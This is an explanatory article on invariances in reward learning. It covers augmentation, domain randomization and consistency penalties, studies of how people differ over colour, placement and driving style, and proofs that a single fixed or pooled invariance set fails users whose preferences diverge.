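# When one person's irrelevant detail is another person's preference: invariances in reward learning

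## What an invariance is and how designers build one into a reward

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to aim for from people's choices, demonstrations or words instead of from a hand-written formula. It produces a reward model, a learned function that takes a piece of behaviour, such as a clip of a robot arm at work or a chatbot's reply, and gives a numerical score for how well it fits what a person wants. A second function, the policy, picks the actions, and training adjusts it until its behaviour earns high scores. Both functions usually work from a representation, an internal summary of the input, and anything the summary leaves out cannot affect the score or the action.

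A reward function has an invariance when some aspect of the situation can change without changing the function's output. A reward model that scores a tidied kitchen identically at noon and at dusk is invariant to lighting. Designers normally choose the invariances before anyone uses the system. This seems harmless for lighting, but less obviously so for the colour of a mug, because one person may never notice it while another sorts mugs by it.

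Many reward models learn from comparisons, since a person can often say which of two clips is better without having a number in mind for either. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. In the form that Verma and Kambhampati (2023) use in *A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the probability that a person prefers clip x to clip y is

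P(x ≻ y) = exp R(x) / (exp R(x) + exp R(y)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(x) − R(y)]))

where R(x) is the sum of the model's rewards over the steps of clip x. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 about 95. Training searches for the R that makes the recorded choices most probable: each comparison adds −log P(chosen ≻ rejected) to a loss, and the training procedure pushes the loss down. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, accordingly treat such scores as an ordering, and only of items like those in the training comparisons.

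### Nuisance and signal

Call any aspect of a situation or behaviour that can vary by itself a factor: colour, placement, the route an arm takes. Let g be a change of one factor that leaves the others alone (repainting a mug, say) and let g·x be the behaviour x after that change. A model R is invariant to the factor if

R(g·x) = R(x) for every behaviour x and every change g of that factor.

This is a statement about the model, and its truth doesn't depend on what anybody wants. If the equation holds when a particular user's own reward replaces R, the factor is a nuisance factor for that user. If it fails for even one x and one g, the factor is a signal factor for that user. The definition is deliberately strict, so colour is a signal factor even for someone who cares about mug colours only when guests are coming.

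Suppose a robot puts away mugs, half of them red and half blue, on a low shelf or a high one. User A wants every mug on the low shelf. User B wants blue mugs low and red mugs high. User C wants the reverse of B. With a reward of 1 for a mug in the right place and 0 for a mug in the wrong one, their preferences look like this:

| | Blue, low | Blue, high | Red, low | Red, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
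| User A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| User C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shelf is a signal factor for all three. If none of them cares which way the handles point, handle direction is a nuisance factor for all three. Colour is a nuisance factor for A but a signal factor for B and C, and nobody could learn this by inspecting the mugs.

B and C agree completely on which factors matter but disagree on the placement of every mug. A model can therefore have the correct invariance set (the list of factors it learns to ignore) for a user and still have a completely wrong reward. Getting the set right is only part of learning a preference, but it determines what the rest of the learning can achieve.

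### What an invariance buys

The first benefit of ignoring colour is that the model needs fewer examples. A model that might respond to colour has to fill in four cells of the table for each user, compared with two for a model that ignores it. With twelve glazes instead of two colours, the first model would have to fill in twenty-four cells and the second still only two. Ignoring colour loses nothing for user A, who presumably has limited patience for answering questions.

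The other gain is protection against spurious correlations, which are links in the training data between a factor and the reward that do not reflect what the user wants. Suppose A answers a few comparisons in which, by chance, the mug on the low shelf is always blue and the mug on the high shelf is always red. Her answers fit both "low is good" and "blue is good", but an invariance to colour rules out the second reading.

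Accidents of this kind are common in real data. In a video of a successful demonstration, later frames are nearly always closer to the finished job, so a model can look accurate by tracking elapsed time. Liang and colleagues found that most of the progress-scoring models they tested followed elapsed time even when it did not match the true state of the task. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) guarded against a related shortcut in a reward model that learns partly from automatically generated comparisons. They reduced every clip to eight evenly spaced frames so that the model could not use a recording's length as a sign of its quality. This is a sensible precaution, but the frames carry hardly any information about how long the job took, which matters to a user who wants it done fast.

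### Augmented copies that keep their labels

The oldest way to build in an invariance is data augmentation. The designer copies a labeled training example, changes one factor in the copy, keeps the label the same, and trains on both.

User A watches two clips, one in which a blue mug goes on the low shelf and one in which it goes on the high shelf, and picks the first. The designer repaints the mug red in both clips and keeps A's answer, which gives a second correct comparison without taking any more of A's time. User B gives the same answer about the blue mug, but for B the same procedure adds a false comparison to the training set, because B does not prefer the red mug on the low shelf. A reward that doesn't depend on colour cannot fit B's preferences at all, as a later section proves. The procedure is mechanical except for the choice of what to alter, and in making that choice the designer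 makes a claim about what the user wants.

Computer vision relied on augmentation for decades before two 2020 papers made it routine in deep reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from a reward. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) padded each 84-by-84-pixel image by four pixels on every side and cropped it back to size at a random position. They require that the alteration leave expected future reward unchanged: Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a), where Q is the expected future reward of taking action a in state s, and f is the alteration with random setting ν. Without the shifts, larger image encoders did worse than smaller ones, a sign that they were memorising their limited data. Adding the shifts largely closed the gap. The paper warns that although a flipped or rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat, the same flip would change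 the reward in many reinforcement-learning tasks.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), Laskin, Lee and colleagues compared ten alterations, three of which discard or scramble the image's colours. On the video game BigFish, an agent trained on 100 levels with random cropping scored 5.4 on unseen levels, while a plain agent trained on 200 scored 4.3, so cropping reduced the number of training levels needed. Colour jitter, which adds noise to the image's hue and brightness, lowered scores on the same game from 1.9 to 1.0 with 100 training levels and from 4.3 to 1.5 with 200. But it helped more than cropping did in a modified version of another game, CoinRun, where the agent was tested on visual themes it had never seen. An alteration that helps in one task can therefore hurt in another, though the BigFish scores, which are averages over three runs, don't show whether the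 agent needed colour or merely found noisy images harder to learn from.

Designers of current robot reward models choose their alterations with more care. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes a model that scores how far a robot has got with a task. Its training images include copies with a hand or box in front of the work area, small changes to the background, or extra objects, and each copy keeps the progress value of its original. The editing rules hold the target object's colour and identity fixed. The designers therefore treated clutter as irrelevant to progress, but allowed that the target's colour might matter.

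The reason for keeping a state's reward label after altering the state can also depend on a narrow fact about the task. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) requires R(s) = R(gs) for a state s and its altered version gs, and justifies this for unfinished tasks because both rewards are zero. This works if the robot is rewarded only for success, but it would not work for a user who also cares how the robot completes the task.

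### A consistency penalty

A reward model trained on altered comparisons with their original labels can still be sensitive to the alteration. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if both clips in a pair are altered in the same way, the label constrains only the difference between their new scores. A model could therefore add five points to the score of every brightened clip and still predict all the brightened comparisons perfectly.

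A consistency penalty closes the gap by comparing each clip with its own altered copy. Verma and Kambhampati use both devices together, for a reward model that learns from images. Their loss is

L = L_comparison + 0.6 × (average over altered copies x′ of ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖)

where R(x) inside the penalty is the list of the model's rewards at each step of the clip, so that the scores have to match moment by moment. The penalty contains no human answer. On its own it would be satisfied by a model that gives everything the same score, and the comparison term is there to rule that out. Contrastive learning, to which a later section returns, makes a similar demand of the representation instead of the score.

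Their alteration uses a Gaussian filter to blur the style in each clip to several different degrees. Pixels that differ from the previous frame count as content, and the rest count as style. (The printed formula blurs the content pixels instead, which contradicts the surrounding text and is presumably a slip.) The training set also includes each blurred pair of clips, labeled with the original answer.

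They tried this on three simulated tasks: a car that must rock its way out of a valley, a walking four-legged robot, and an arm that sweeps a puck into a goal. The first two used 1,000 comparisons each and the third 10,000. In all three, the resulting policy outperformed PEBBLE, the method they built on, with the clearest advantage early in training. The evidence is thin, since they report the results only as learning curves and call the investigation preliminary. More importantly here, they used each simulator's built-in reward instead of people to judge the comparisons, so each task had only one simulated "user" and there could be no disagreement about what counts as style.

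The designer has judged that only things that move matter. This is reasonable for a walking robot, but in user B's kitchen, a label on the high shelf reading "red mugs" never moves, so the method would blur it.

By definition, an invariance either holds or doesn't, but a penalty can enforce it more or less strongly, depending on a weight that the designer also chooses. With a small weight on a colour penalty, the reward model could still learn from B's answers to score red and blue mugs differently, but a very large weight would prevent that.

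### A randomized simulator

Domain randomization varies the training world itself, using a simulator to alter the scene before an image is made. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes this from augmentation, which can alter only an existing image.

The classic demonstration uses an object detector rather than a reward model. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate geometric objects on a table using only simulated images. For every image, they randomized the lighting, the camera position and the textures of the objects, table, floor and robot, and included up to ten distracting objects. The textures were random flat colours, gradients or checker patterns, with no attempt at realism. On 480 webcam images of real objects, the detectors were accurate to about 1.5 cm on average.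 They had to rely on size and shape, because any object could have any colour in training.

Tobin and colleagues randomized the objects' positions as well, but the detectors did not learn to ignore position, because position was the label they were trained to predict. Varying a factor produces an invariance only if the label stays the same as the factor varies. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalizes this. An image o(x, e) depends on relevant properties x and irrelevant properties e, and training minimizes the average error in predicting a label y over random draws of both. If y is independent of e, this training encourages predictions that ignore e. The designer has to decide whether that condition holds, and the answer can differ between users. The correct shelf for a mug depends on its colour for user B but not for user A.

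Randomizing textures is now common practice. *AffordSim* (2026), a generator of robot training data, lists lighting, object texture and object pose among its "standard" axes of randomization. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) trained a mobile kitchen robot's policy entirely on simulated data, including about 200,000 trajectories in 100 generated houses, with furniture heights, arrangements, cabinets and materials varying between scenes. The policy reached 54.4 per cent average task progress in a real mock kitchen, ahead of a competing policy trained on 50 real demonstrations per task from that kitchen. With 200 demonstrations per task, the competitor reached 67.8 per cent there but only 29 per cent in a real home, while the simulator-trained policy did about as well in the home as in the mock kitchen. These results suggest that broad variation in training helps, though pre-training and other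 parts of the method may account for some of the improvement.

One of Baik and Lee's tasks is to put a mug in the sink. Every mug goes in the same sink whatever its glaze, so random glazes would do no harm, and the imagined user is somebody like A. Designers need to choose differently when colour matters, as in a task from *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, where the robot sorts red, blue, green and yellow objects onto paper of the matching colour. The benchmark's appearance randomization covers backgrounds, lighting and table surfaces. Its designers decide which kinds of randomization to switch on for each type of task, rather than using one list for all tasks, but the list is still the same for every user.

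*RoboAug* (2026) treats the correct action as unchanged when the scenery changes, and openly calls this "a modeling assumption" for the particular variations under study. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* that designers can do little better than assume before a robot is deployed, because they cannot know what its owner will want. In their example, a robot that has seen only ceramic and metal mugs arrives in a home with a glass one. If the owner wants all mugs handled alike, material is a nuisance factor, and the robot can reuse what it knows. If the owner regards the glass object as a cup, "get my mug" excludes it, and material is a signal factor.

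## Evidence that people differ over colour, placement and route

The mug owners described so far are invented, and a designer needs personalized invariances only if real people differ in the way those owners do. Studies of tidying clearly show that people put the same objects in different places. There is much less evidence on colour, and the evidence on movement is about driving style, not route. It is also hard to show that people disagree about which factors matter, rather than how much they matter, because few researchers let participants say that a factor doesn't matter to them.

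### Three kinds of difference

Suppose that a user's reward is a weighted sum of factors:

R(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x)

Here f₁ is 1 if a mug is on the low shelf and 0 otherwise, and f₂ is 1 if the mug follows user B's colour rule (blue low, red high) and 0 otherwise. User A has the weights (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0, −1), apart from a constant that cancels in comparisons.

B and C disagree about every mug because their weights have opposite signs. A is indifferent to the arrangement, while B cares about it. A fourth user, D, with the weights (0, 0.5), would differ from B only in strength of preference. D likes the same arrangement as B but would give it up more readily for something else, such as having a favourite mug within reach.

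Only the difference between A and B changes the invariance set. A model for B, C and D has to keep colour and learn a separate weight for each of them. In practice, it can take a great many answers to distinguish very weak concern, such as a weight of 0.01, from indifference, which is a weight of zero.

A photograph of someone's shelf is poor evidence of whether they care where their mugs go. Two people who put mugs wherever there is room will end up with different shelves, though neither would mind the other's arrangement. To find out whether placement matters to someone, a researcher has to observe them more than once, let them answer "either is fine", or ask how much it matters.

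### Colour

The most direct evidence on colour comes from an artificial task. In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) built a web-based tidying simulator and collected arrangements from 75 people recruited through a link on social media. In two of the scenes, each person had to divide abstract objects into two lines, either by shape or by colour. A neural network compressed each person's arrangements into a pair of numbers. When the researchers plotted these pairs, people who had sorted by colour formed a separate cluster from those who had sorted by shape.

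The choice also seems to carry over from one scene to the next. For eight people held out of training, the network was given the person's arrangement of one abstract scene and predicted their arrangement of the other. These people gave its predictions average scores of 9.6 and 9.7 out of 10 for the two scenes, against 5.5 and 6.2 for arrangements copied from a random other person. Neatness probably explains some of that gap, since a cruder personalized method that could group the objects correctly but lined them up badly scored only 6.6 and 7.3.

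Some people organize by colour and others don't, but the instructions forced everyone to choose between colour and shape. A person who cared about neither was still assigned to a cluster, and a person who cared about both, but slightly more about shape, looked the same as a person who ignored colour altogether. The task therefore shows which factor mattered more to each person, but provides only weak evidence of indifference.

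People who sort freely may not use colour much. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, asked 15 people to sort 26 toys into up to six boxes. One group kept all the building blocks together, while another separated standard bricks, car-shaped blocks and the rest. Both schemes depend on the kind of block, but they are only two examples from a small sample, and some participants may have sorted by colour.

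Benchmarks for household robots contain many more colour rules, but a rule that a researcher wrote is not evidence of anyone's preference. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could infer a tidying rule from a few examples. One such rule was to put light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. They wrote all 96 scenarios themselves, and 27 involve sorting by an attribute such as material. A language model that relied on common sense alone put only 45.6 per cent of new objects in the correct place according to the benchmark. The low score reflects the wide variety of rules that the researchers deliberately included, and doesn't measure how much households vary.

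Wu and colleagues recruited 40 people from their own institutions. Each read the example placements in 24 scenarios and judged which of two sets of further placements fitted better. Their choices matched the benchmark's answers 82 per cent of the time, so people can recognize a stated preference, but nobody reported a preference of their own. In the packing study *Pack It My Way* (2026), participants chose how tightly to pack, but the experimenters assigned the categories for grouping objects, so the groupings are not evidence of participants' own preferences either.

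### Placement

The largest set of answers about placement comes from an online grocery survey by Abdo and colleagues, who asked 1,284 people whether they would put pairs of items, such as coffee and honey, on the same shelf. Of the 37,597 answers, 47.9 per cent were "no", 29.2 per cent "maybe" and 22.9 per cent "yes". People tended to agree on some pairs, putting pepper with spices and keeping candy away from olive oil. On others, the answers clustered at more than one point on the scale, though some of that spread is normal noise in an online survey.

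This format can detect opposite preferences, because one person can answer "yes" to a pair and another "no". It also comes closer than most to recording indifference, but "maybe" can mean "I don't mind", "it depends how much room there is" or "I haven't thought about it".

Abdo and colleagues also tested how well the average of other people's answers predicts an individual's answer. The average correctly predicted a person's answer 50 per cent of the time. A method that had seen 12 of the person's own answers, and could look for people with similar tastes, managed 65 per cent. Almost all of the improvement came from telling "maybe" apart from a definite answer. Both methods rarely confused "yes" with "no", doing so about 2.5 per cent of the time. Opposite views could still have been common, because the average of a "yes" and a "no" is a "maybe".

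Their smaller tests suggest that the differences are more than noise. They had 15 people arrange 17 groceries on up to six shelves, then removed some of the items and asked 15 strangers to put them back as the owner would. With two items missing, the strangers put 7 per cent on the wrong shelf. With four to twelve missing, they got between a quarter and a third wrong. Strangers could therefore infer much of an owner's scheme from a half-full shelf. But people are not perfectly consistent. When the researchers computed arrangements from 16 people's complete answers about 11 items, only five people accepted theirs unchanged, and people moved two items on average.

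Kapelyukh and Johns found opposite preferences in how people set a dinner table, with left-handed and right-handed people forming separate clusters. Averaging other people's fork positions gave a position 15 cm from the user's own, compared with 1.2 cm for the personalized prediction. For the plate, the average was off by only 1.6 cm, and personalization did not improve on it. Averaging mirror-image settings presumably puts the fork where nobody wants it, whereas the plate goes in front of the diner in both settings.

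More recent studies use fuller rooms. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) had 63 people drag objects into place in pictures of two kitchen and two living-room scenes. The researchers compared every pair of people by Jaccard similarity, the number of placements the two share divided by the number of distinct placements either made. The mean was 0.27, with 0.33 for kitchens and 0.22 for living rooms. If two people place the same set of objects, 0.27 means they agree on roughly four objects in ten.

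That figure is low, but it does not distinguish disagreement from indifference. Fashae and colleagues suggest that people's placements vary more in living rooms because a book or a decoration can sensibly go in several places. If so, some of the variation comes from people who would have been happy with another person's layout.

Fashae and colleagues also asked participants how far they agreed with statements about their own reasoning, such as having placed each item according to everyday routine. The statements covered fit with the room, habit, keeping related things together, and common expectations. On average, participants gave more importance to the first two. The researchers conclude that people share a set of considerations but weight them differently. If so, most disagreement would be about how much each consideration matters.

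But the study's design makes that conclusion hard to avoid. The researchers assumed that four shared considerations could represent everybody's preferences, and the weights in their model run from 0 to 1, so no one can have a negative weight. Two people who both follow their routines closely can still want the kettle in different places, and the importance ratings would not show it. In the free-text comments, some participants mentioned aesthetics, which is where one would expect colour to appear but is not one of the four considerations.

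A better test of indifference is to have the same person arrange things repeatedly. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) did this with 72 online workers, each of whom arranged six sets of objects in one space, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. They give the example of a user who might keep all the mugs together but put them on either the left or the right shelf. For such a user, the grouping of objects is a signal factor and the choice between two identical shelves is a nuisance factor.

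Ramachandruni and Chernova compared five real users of a fridge with two rule-based users modelled on those in TidyBot. The real users were less consistent from one arrangement to the next, and the similarity between pairs of users varied more. Written rules therefore seem to understate how much people differ and how much variation they tolerate. However, the set of objects changed each time, so users may have moved an item because the objects around it were different. Some placements may also be accidents, such as a coffee mug in the fridge, which the researchers mention as noise that their method does not filter out.

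In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about leniency. For each of 15 objects, 200 people reported which rooms they keep it in, what lies near it, and how fixed its place is, on a scale from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets scored at least 4.3, mugs were in the middle, and chargers were among the lowest. A low rating suggests indifference, though a charger may move around because its owner is careless rather than because they like it that way.

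The same people then judged predictions of where an object would be, without knowing which method had made them. They favoured predictions tailored to a resident's personality traits mainly for the loosely placed objects. For the fixed ones, predictions from the general pattern across all residents did well. Li and colleagues therefore designed a search robot that personalizes more when an object's place is less fixed. But the robot uses one score per object for everybody, although the earlier definition makes indifference a property of the person. It would therefore follow the general pattern even for a resident who leaves the toothbrush in a different room every day.

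### Manner of movement and route

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studied 15 students in a driving simulator. Each participant drove a 9.6-mile track and, in a later session, rode in four simulated autonomous cars: an aggressive one, a defensive one, one that copied another participant, and one that copied their own driving. They were not told that the last car copied them. They rated each car for everyday use on a seven-point scale. The researchers gave every driving style a single defensiveness score, based on measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through a turn.

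Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and on average people wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did. This preference was clearest when the car had to change lanes with fast traffic approaching and when it turned left at a junction. In another lane-changing task, several participants drove more defensively than any of the other cars available, and the styles they chose were on average more aggressive than their own.

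Such ratings can reveal preferences of opposite sign, since a change that makes a car more cautious may please one passenger and annoy another. They could in principle reveal indifference too, because a passenger could give several cars the same top rating. But Basu and colleagues counted each tied car as a separate preferred style, so their analysis doesn't distinguish a passenger who liked two styles equally from one who had no view. They also don't report how many people wanted each style, so the amount of disagreement is unclear.

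In the driving experiment, 80 to 93 per cent of participants, depending on the task, preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their own style correctly. One participant complained that a car left more room than they would have, although the car was reproducing their own driving. This experiment is a reason for some caution about the tidying studies, most of which infer what people want from what they did.

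None of this concerns route, because the cars in the second session followed the same roads the participants had driven. Abdo and colleagues mention a platform on which online workers mark segments of a robot's path as desirable or not, to train a cost function for path planning. These labels record human judgments about routes, but a function fitted to pooled labels describes what people like on the whole. To find disagreement, a researcher would have to compare the labels different people gave to the same path.

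## Why one fixed set of invariances fails users who disagree

The tidying studies suggest that some people sort by colour and others don't. A short proof shows that if a designer puts colour in one invariance set for everyone, the colour-sorters' rewards become impossible to learn.

### A colour-blind reward

Let φ(x) be the representation of a behaviour x, and suppose it leaves out colour, so that φ(g·x) = φ(x) for every repainting g. Any reward computed from this representation has the form R(x) = h(φ(x)) for some function h, and therefore

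R(g·x) = h(φ(g·x)) = h(φ(x)) = R(x)

A red mug and a blue mug get the same score on the low shelf and the same score on the high shelf. Let d be the low shelf's score minus the high shelf's, so d is the same for both colours. User B wants blue mugs low and red mugs high, which the scores can't represent because d would have to be positive for blue mugs and negative for red ones. This argument doesn't depend on h or on the training data, so neither a larger network nor more answers from B would help.

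User A wants every mug low, so a reward that doesn't depend on colour can satisfy A every time, as long as d is positive. For user B, either sign of d is right for one colour and wrong for the other, so such a reward satisfies B half the time when there are equal numbers of red and blue mugs.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for classifiers. An invariant classifier must give the same answer for all inputs that its invariance treats as identical. Its error rate on those inputs is therefore at least the share whose correct answer differs from the most common one, and a flexible enough classifier can achieve this minimum. If 80 per cent of B's mugs are blue, the lowest possible error is 20 per cent. If B owns only blue mugs, it is zero, because the invariance then equates blue mugs only with mugs that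 never turn up.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) draws the same distinction and concludes that an invariance necessarily harms learning when it contradicts the correct answers. Such an invariance does raise the lowest error a model can achieve. But if a household with one red mug in twenty has given only a handful of answers, a model that ignores colour might still do better than a flexible one trained on so little data.

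Half of B's answers favour the low shelf and half the high one, so a colour-blind model trained on them has the lowest Bradley–Terry loss at d = 0, where it does no better than guessing. More answers only narrow the estimate around zero, with a standard error of about 2/√n (0.2 after 100 answers and 0.02 after 10,000), so the data seem to show more and more firmly that B doesn't care where mugs go.

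The poor fit could at least serve as a warning. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) describes methods that infer, along with the reward, how confident the robot should be that its representation can express what the person wants. Low confidence is a reason to ask for help. But a user who answers carelessly would produce an equally poor fit, and a rich representation may fit the answers for the wrong reason. If B's red mugs are all tall, a model that ignores colour can explain B's choices by height until B buys a short red mug.

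Once the robot has detected a problem, the remedy depends on the cause. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the robot uses data augmentation to repair features it has learned badly. It asks the person for new data when a feature is missing altogether, as colour is from a colour-blind representation.

### Pooling A with B

Most reward models learn from many people at once. Suppose A and B answer equally often, and each question asks where one mug should go, with red and blue mugs equally common. A always chooses the low shelf, and B chooses it half the time, so it wins 75 per cent of the comparisons. A colour-blind model then learns

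d = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

and a policy that maximizes this reward puts every mug on the low shelf. A is perfectly served, while all of B's red mugs are in the wrong place.

Adding colour back to the model's input solves only part of the problem, because the input also lacks the user's identity. The table shows the result of each combination if the policy breaks ties at random.

| Input to the reward model | What it learns from A and B | A's mugs placed correctly | B's mugs placed correctly |
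|---|---|---|---|
| Neither colour nor user | Every mug low | 100% | 50% |
| Colour only | Blue low, red tied | 75% | 75% |
| User only | Low for A, tied for B | 100% | 50% |
| Colour and user | Each user's own rule | 100% | 100% |

Repainting B's clips creates false comparisons that can make a model ignore colour even when colour is in its input. If the designer adds a repainted copy of every clip B has judged and keeps the labels, half the labels for each colour favour each shelf, and the model learns that B is indifferent. More generally, if repainted copies make up a share f of the training set, the model scores B's correct shelf higher by ln((1 − f)/f), which is 2.20 when f is a tenth and zero when f is a half.

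The same danger applies to demonstrations. Peng and colleagues augment a user's demonstration by copying it for each value an irrelevant factor can take, while keeping the user's actions the same. One of their test environments has 81 colours, so wrongly treating colour as irrelevant could add as many as 80 bad demonstrations to one good one. Their method therefore asks the user before making the copies.

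### Pooling B with C

The opposite error occurs when users care about the same factor in opposite ways. User C wants blue mugs high and red mugs low, the opposite of B. If B and C answer equally often and the model's input includes colour, each shelf is chosen in half the comparisons for each colour, so every score comes out equal. A designer who tested this model would find that repainting a mug changed nothing, and might reasonably add colour to the invariance set, even though both users care only about colour.

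Adding A makes the result more misleading. If A, B and C contribute equally, users choose the low shelf in two-thirds of the comparisons for blue mugs (from A and B) and two-thirds for red mugs (from A and C). The learned reward therefore prefers the low shelf by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for every mug. This matches the ranking of A, who doesn't care about colour, even though B and C do.

An even split can have several causes, and Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish between them. People might each be answering at random, they might be divided into two firm camps, or they might not mind either way and pick something because they must. Random error calls for averaging, firm camps call for personalization, and indifference might justify an invariance.

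Two changes to the questions can tell these cases apart. The first is to ask each person the same question twice. Two people drawn at random from a population of Bs and Cs disagree half the time, but each person gives the same answer both times. In general, the rate of disagreement between people minus the rate within a person equals τ/2, where τ measures lasting differences between people. For Bs and Cs the gap is 0.5, so τ is 1, its maximum. The gap is zero both for people who answer at random and for indifferent people who toss a coin each time. The second change is to add an "either is fine" option, which separates those two groups.

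Saravanan and colleagues needed both changes to choose the right response reliably in their simulations. The simulated data followed the assumptions of the proofs, so the simulations test the mathematics but aren't evidence about people. The result for repeated questions also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's preferences. Someone who remembers their first answer and sticks to it will seem to have a firmer preference than they do.

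### Hidden context and the Borda count

B's identity affects B's answers but is not an input to the pooled reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, and they worked out what a Bradley–Terry model learns in its presence. Let p(a, b) be the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers a to b, counting a tie as one half. The Borda count of an option a, named after a voting rule, is its average chance of winning against the options in the set 𝒜:

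BC(a) = (1/|𝒜|) × Σ_b p(a, b)

Their theorem states that the learned reward ranks a above b if and only if BC(a) > BC(b). It assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a training procedure that can choose any reward function.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of a closely related version. When the loss is at its minimum, each option's average predicted chance of winning equals its average actual chance, which is its Borda count. The predicted chance rises with the option's score, so scores and Borda counts rank the options in the same order.

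Pooling A and B, with colour in the input, gives a blue mug a Borda count of 0.75 on the low shelf and 0.25 on the high shelf. A red mug gets 0.5 on either shelf, which is the tie in the table above. Pooling B and C makes all four counts 0.5.

Borda counts ignore how strongly users hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The poorer students need that information badly, but the comparisons record only which reply each user preferred, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers also proved that such comparisons do not contain enough information to rank options by their average value to users, so no learning method can always avoid this problem. Training a chatbot on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model,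 does not help either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization, a popular method of this kind, also follows the Borda count.

A designer-fixed invariance violates the theorem's last assumption, because the training procedure can no longer choose freely among all reward functions, and this can make matters worse. Suppose every user is like B, and four mugs in five are red. The high shelf wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, so a colour-blind model learns d ≈ −1.39. A policy that follows it puts every mug high, including the blue mugs, which every user wants low. Halpern and colleagues describe a more general theorem of this kind for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. With the usual losses, the learned reward can reverse a preference between two replies that everyone in the population shares.

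Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context by learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53 per cent for the two combined, so the method did detect the hidden context. It would be less informative about B and C. When every comparison splits evenly, the average scores are all equal and the model predicts 50 per cent however wide the ranges are, so it cannot distinguish two opposed camps from people answering at random.

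### The invariances that everyone shares

Invariance to a factor is safe for a user if that factor is a nuisance factor for them. The largest set of factors that can safely be ignored for all users is therefore the intersection of their individual sets of nuisance factors. As users are added, this intersection can only shrink or stay the same.

Suppose each user ignores a given factor with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all n users ignore it is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below one half at seven users and is about 0.12 at 20. If a designer starts with ten such factors, on average only 1.2 of them are safe to ignore for all 20 users.

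Independence is an illustrative assumption. People who share a home or a culture probably care about similar things, which makes the intersection shrink more slowly. If all 20 users shared a single opinion, the factor would still be safe with probability 0.9. Some factors, such as flicker in the robot's camera, may well be irrelevant to everyone's preferences. But colour and placement are unlikely to stay in the intersection for a large population, because one person who cares about them is enough to exclude them.

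A designer could build in only the invariances that all users share. Every user's reward could then be learned, but each user would have to provide more data. Each additional two-valued factor doubles the number of cells in the table of preferences, so ten of them multiply it by 1,024. Real models generalize across cells and need far fewer answers than that. Even so, *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) warns that a representation that keeps the whole input would need a massive amount of varied data to support a robust reward, and such data are expensive to collect from people. User A would also lose the protection against spurious correlations that colour-blindness provided. A later section describes an attempt to avoid these problems by using representations that keep all factors and choosing the invariances for each user.

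### Following the majority

A designer who instead discards each factor that most users ignore can still fail most users. The rule fails only a minority on any one factor, but these minorities can add up to a majority. Suppose there are ten factors, and each user cares about each one with probability 0.1, again independently. Most users ignore any given factor, so the designer discards all ten. Yet the chance that a user cares about at least one of them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

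Training on a single pooled reward can override a minority's preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to write film reviews, using preferences from two artificial groups. The majority, 80 per cent, preferred positive reviews and barely cared about length, while the minority preferred short reviews and barely cared about tone. After training with a single pooled reward, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

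With a larger model, they varied the relative sizes of two groups whose preferences GPT-4 simulated. When the groups were equal, the pooled reward model predicted their choices with 67 and 70 per cent accuracy. When one group was ten times the size of the other, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than chance. Neither experiment used real people's disagreements, so the figures show how pooling behaves but don't measure how large the problem is in practice.

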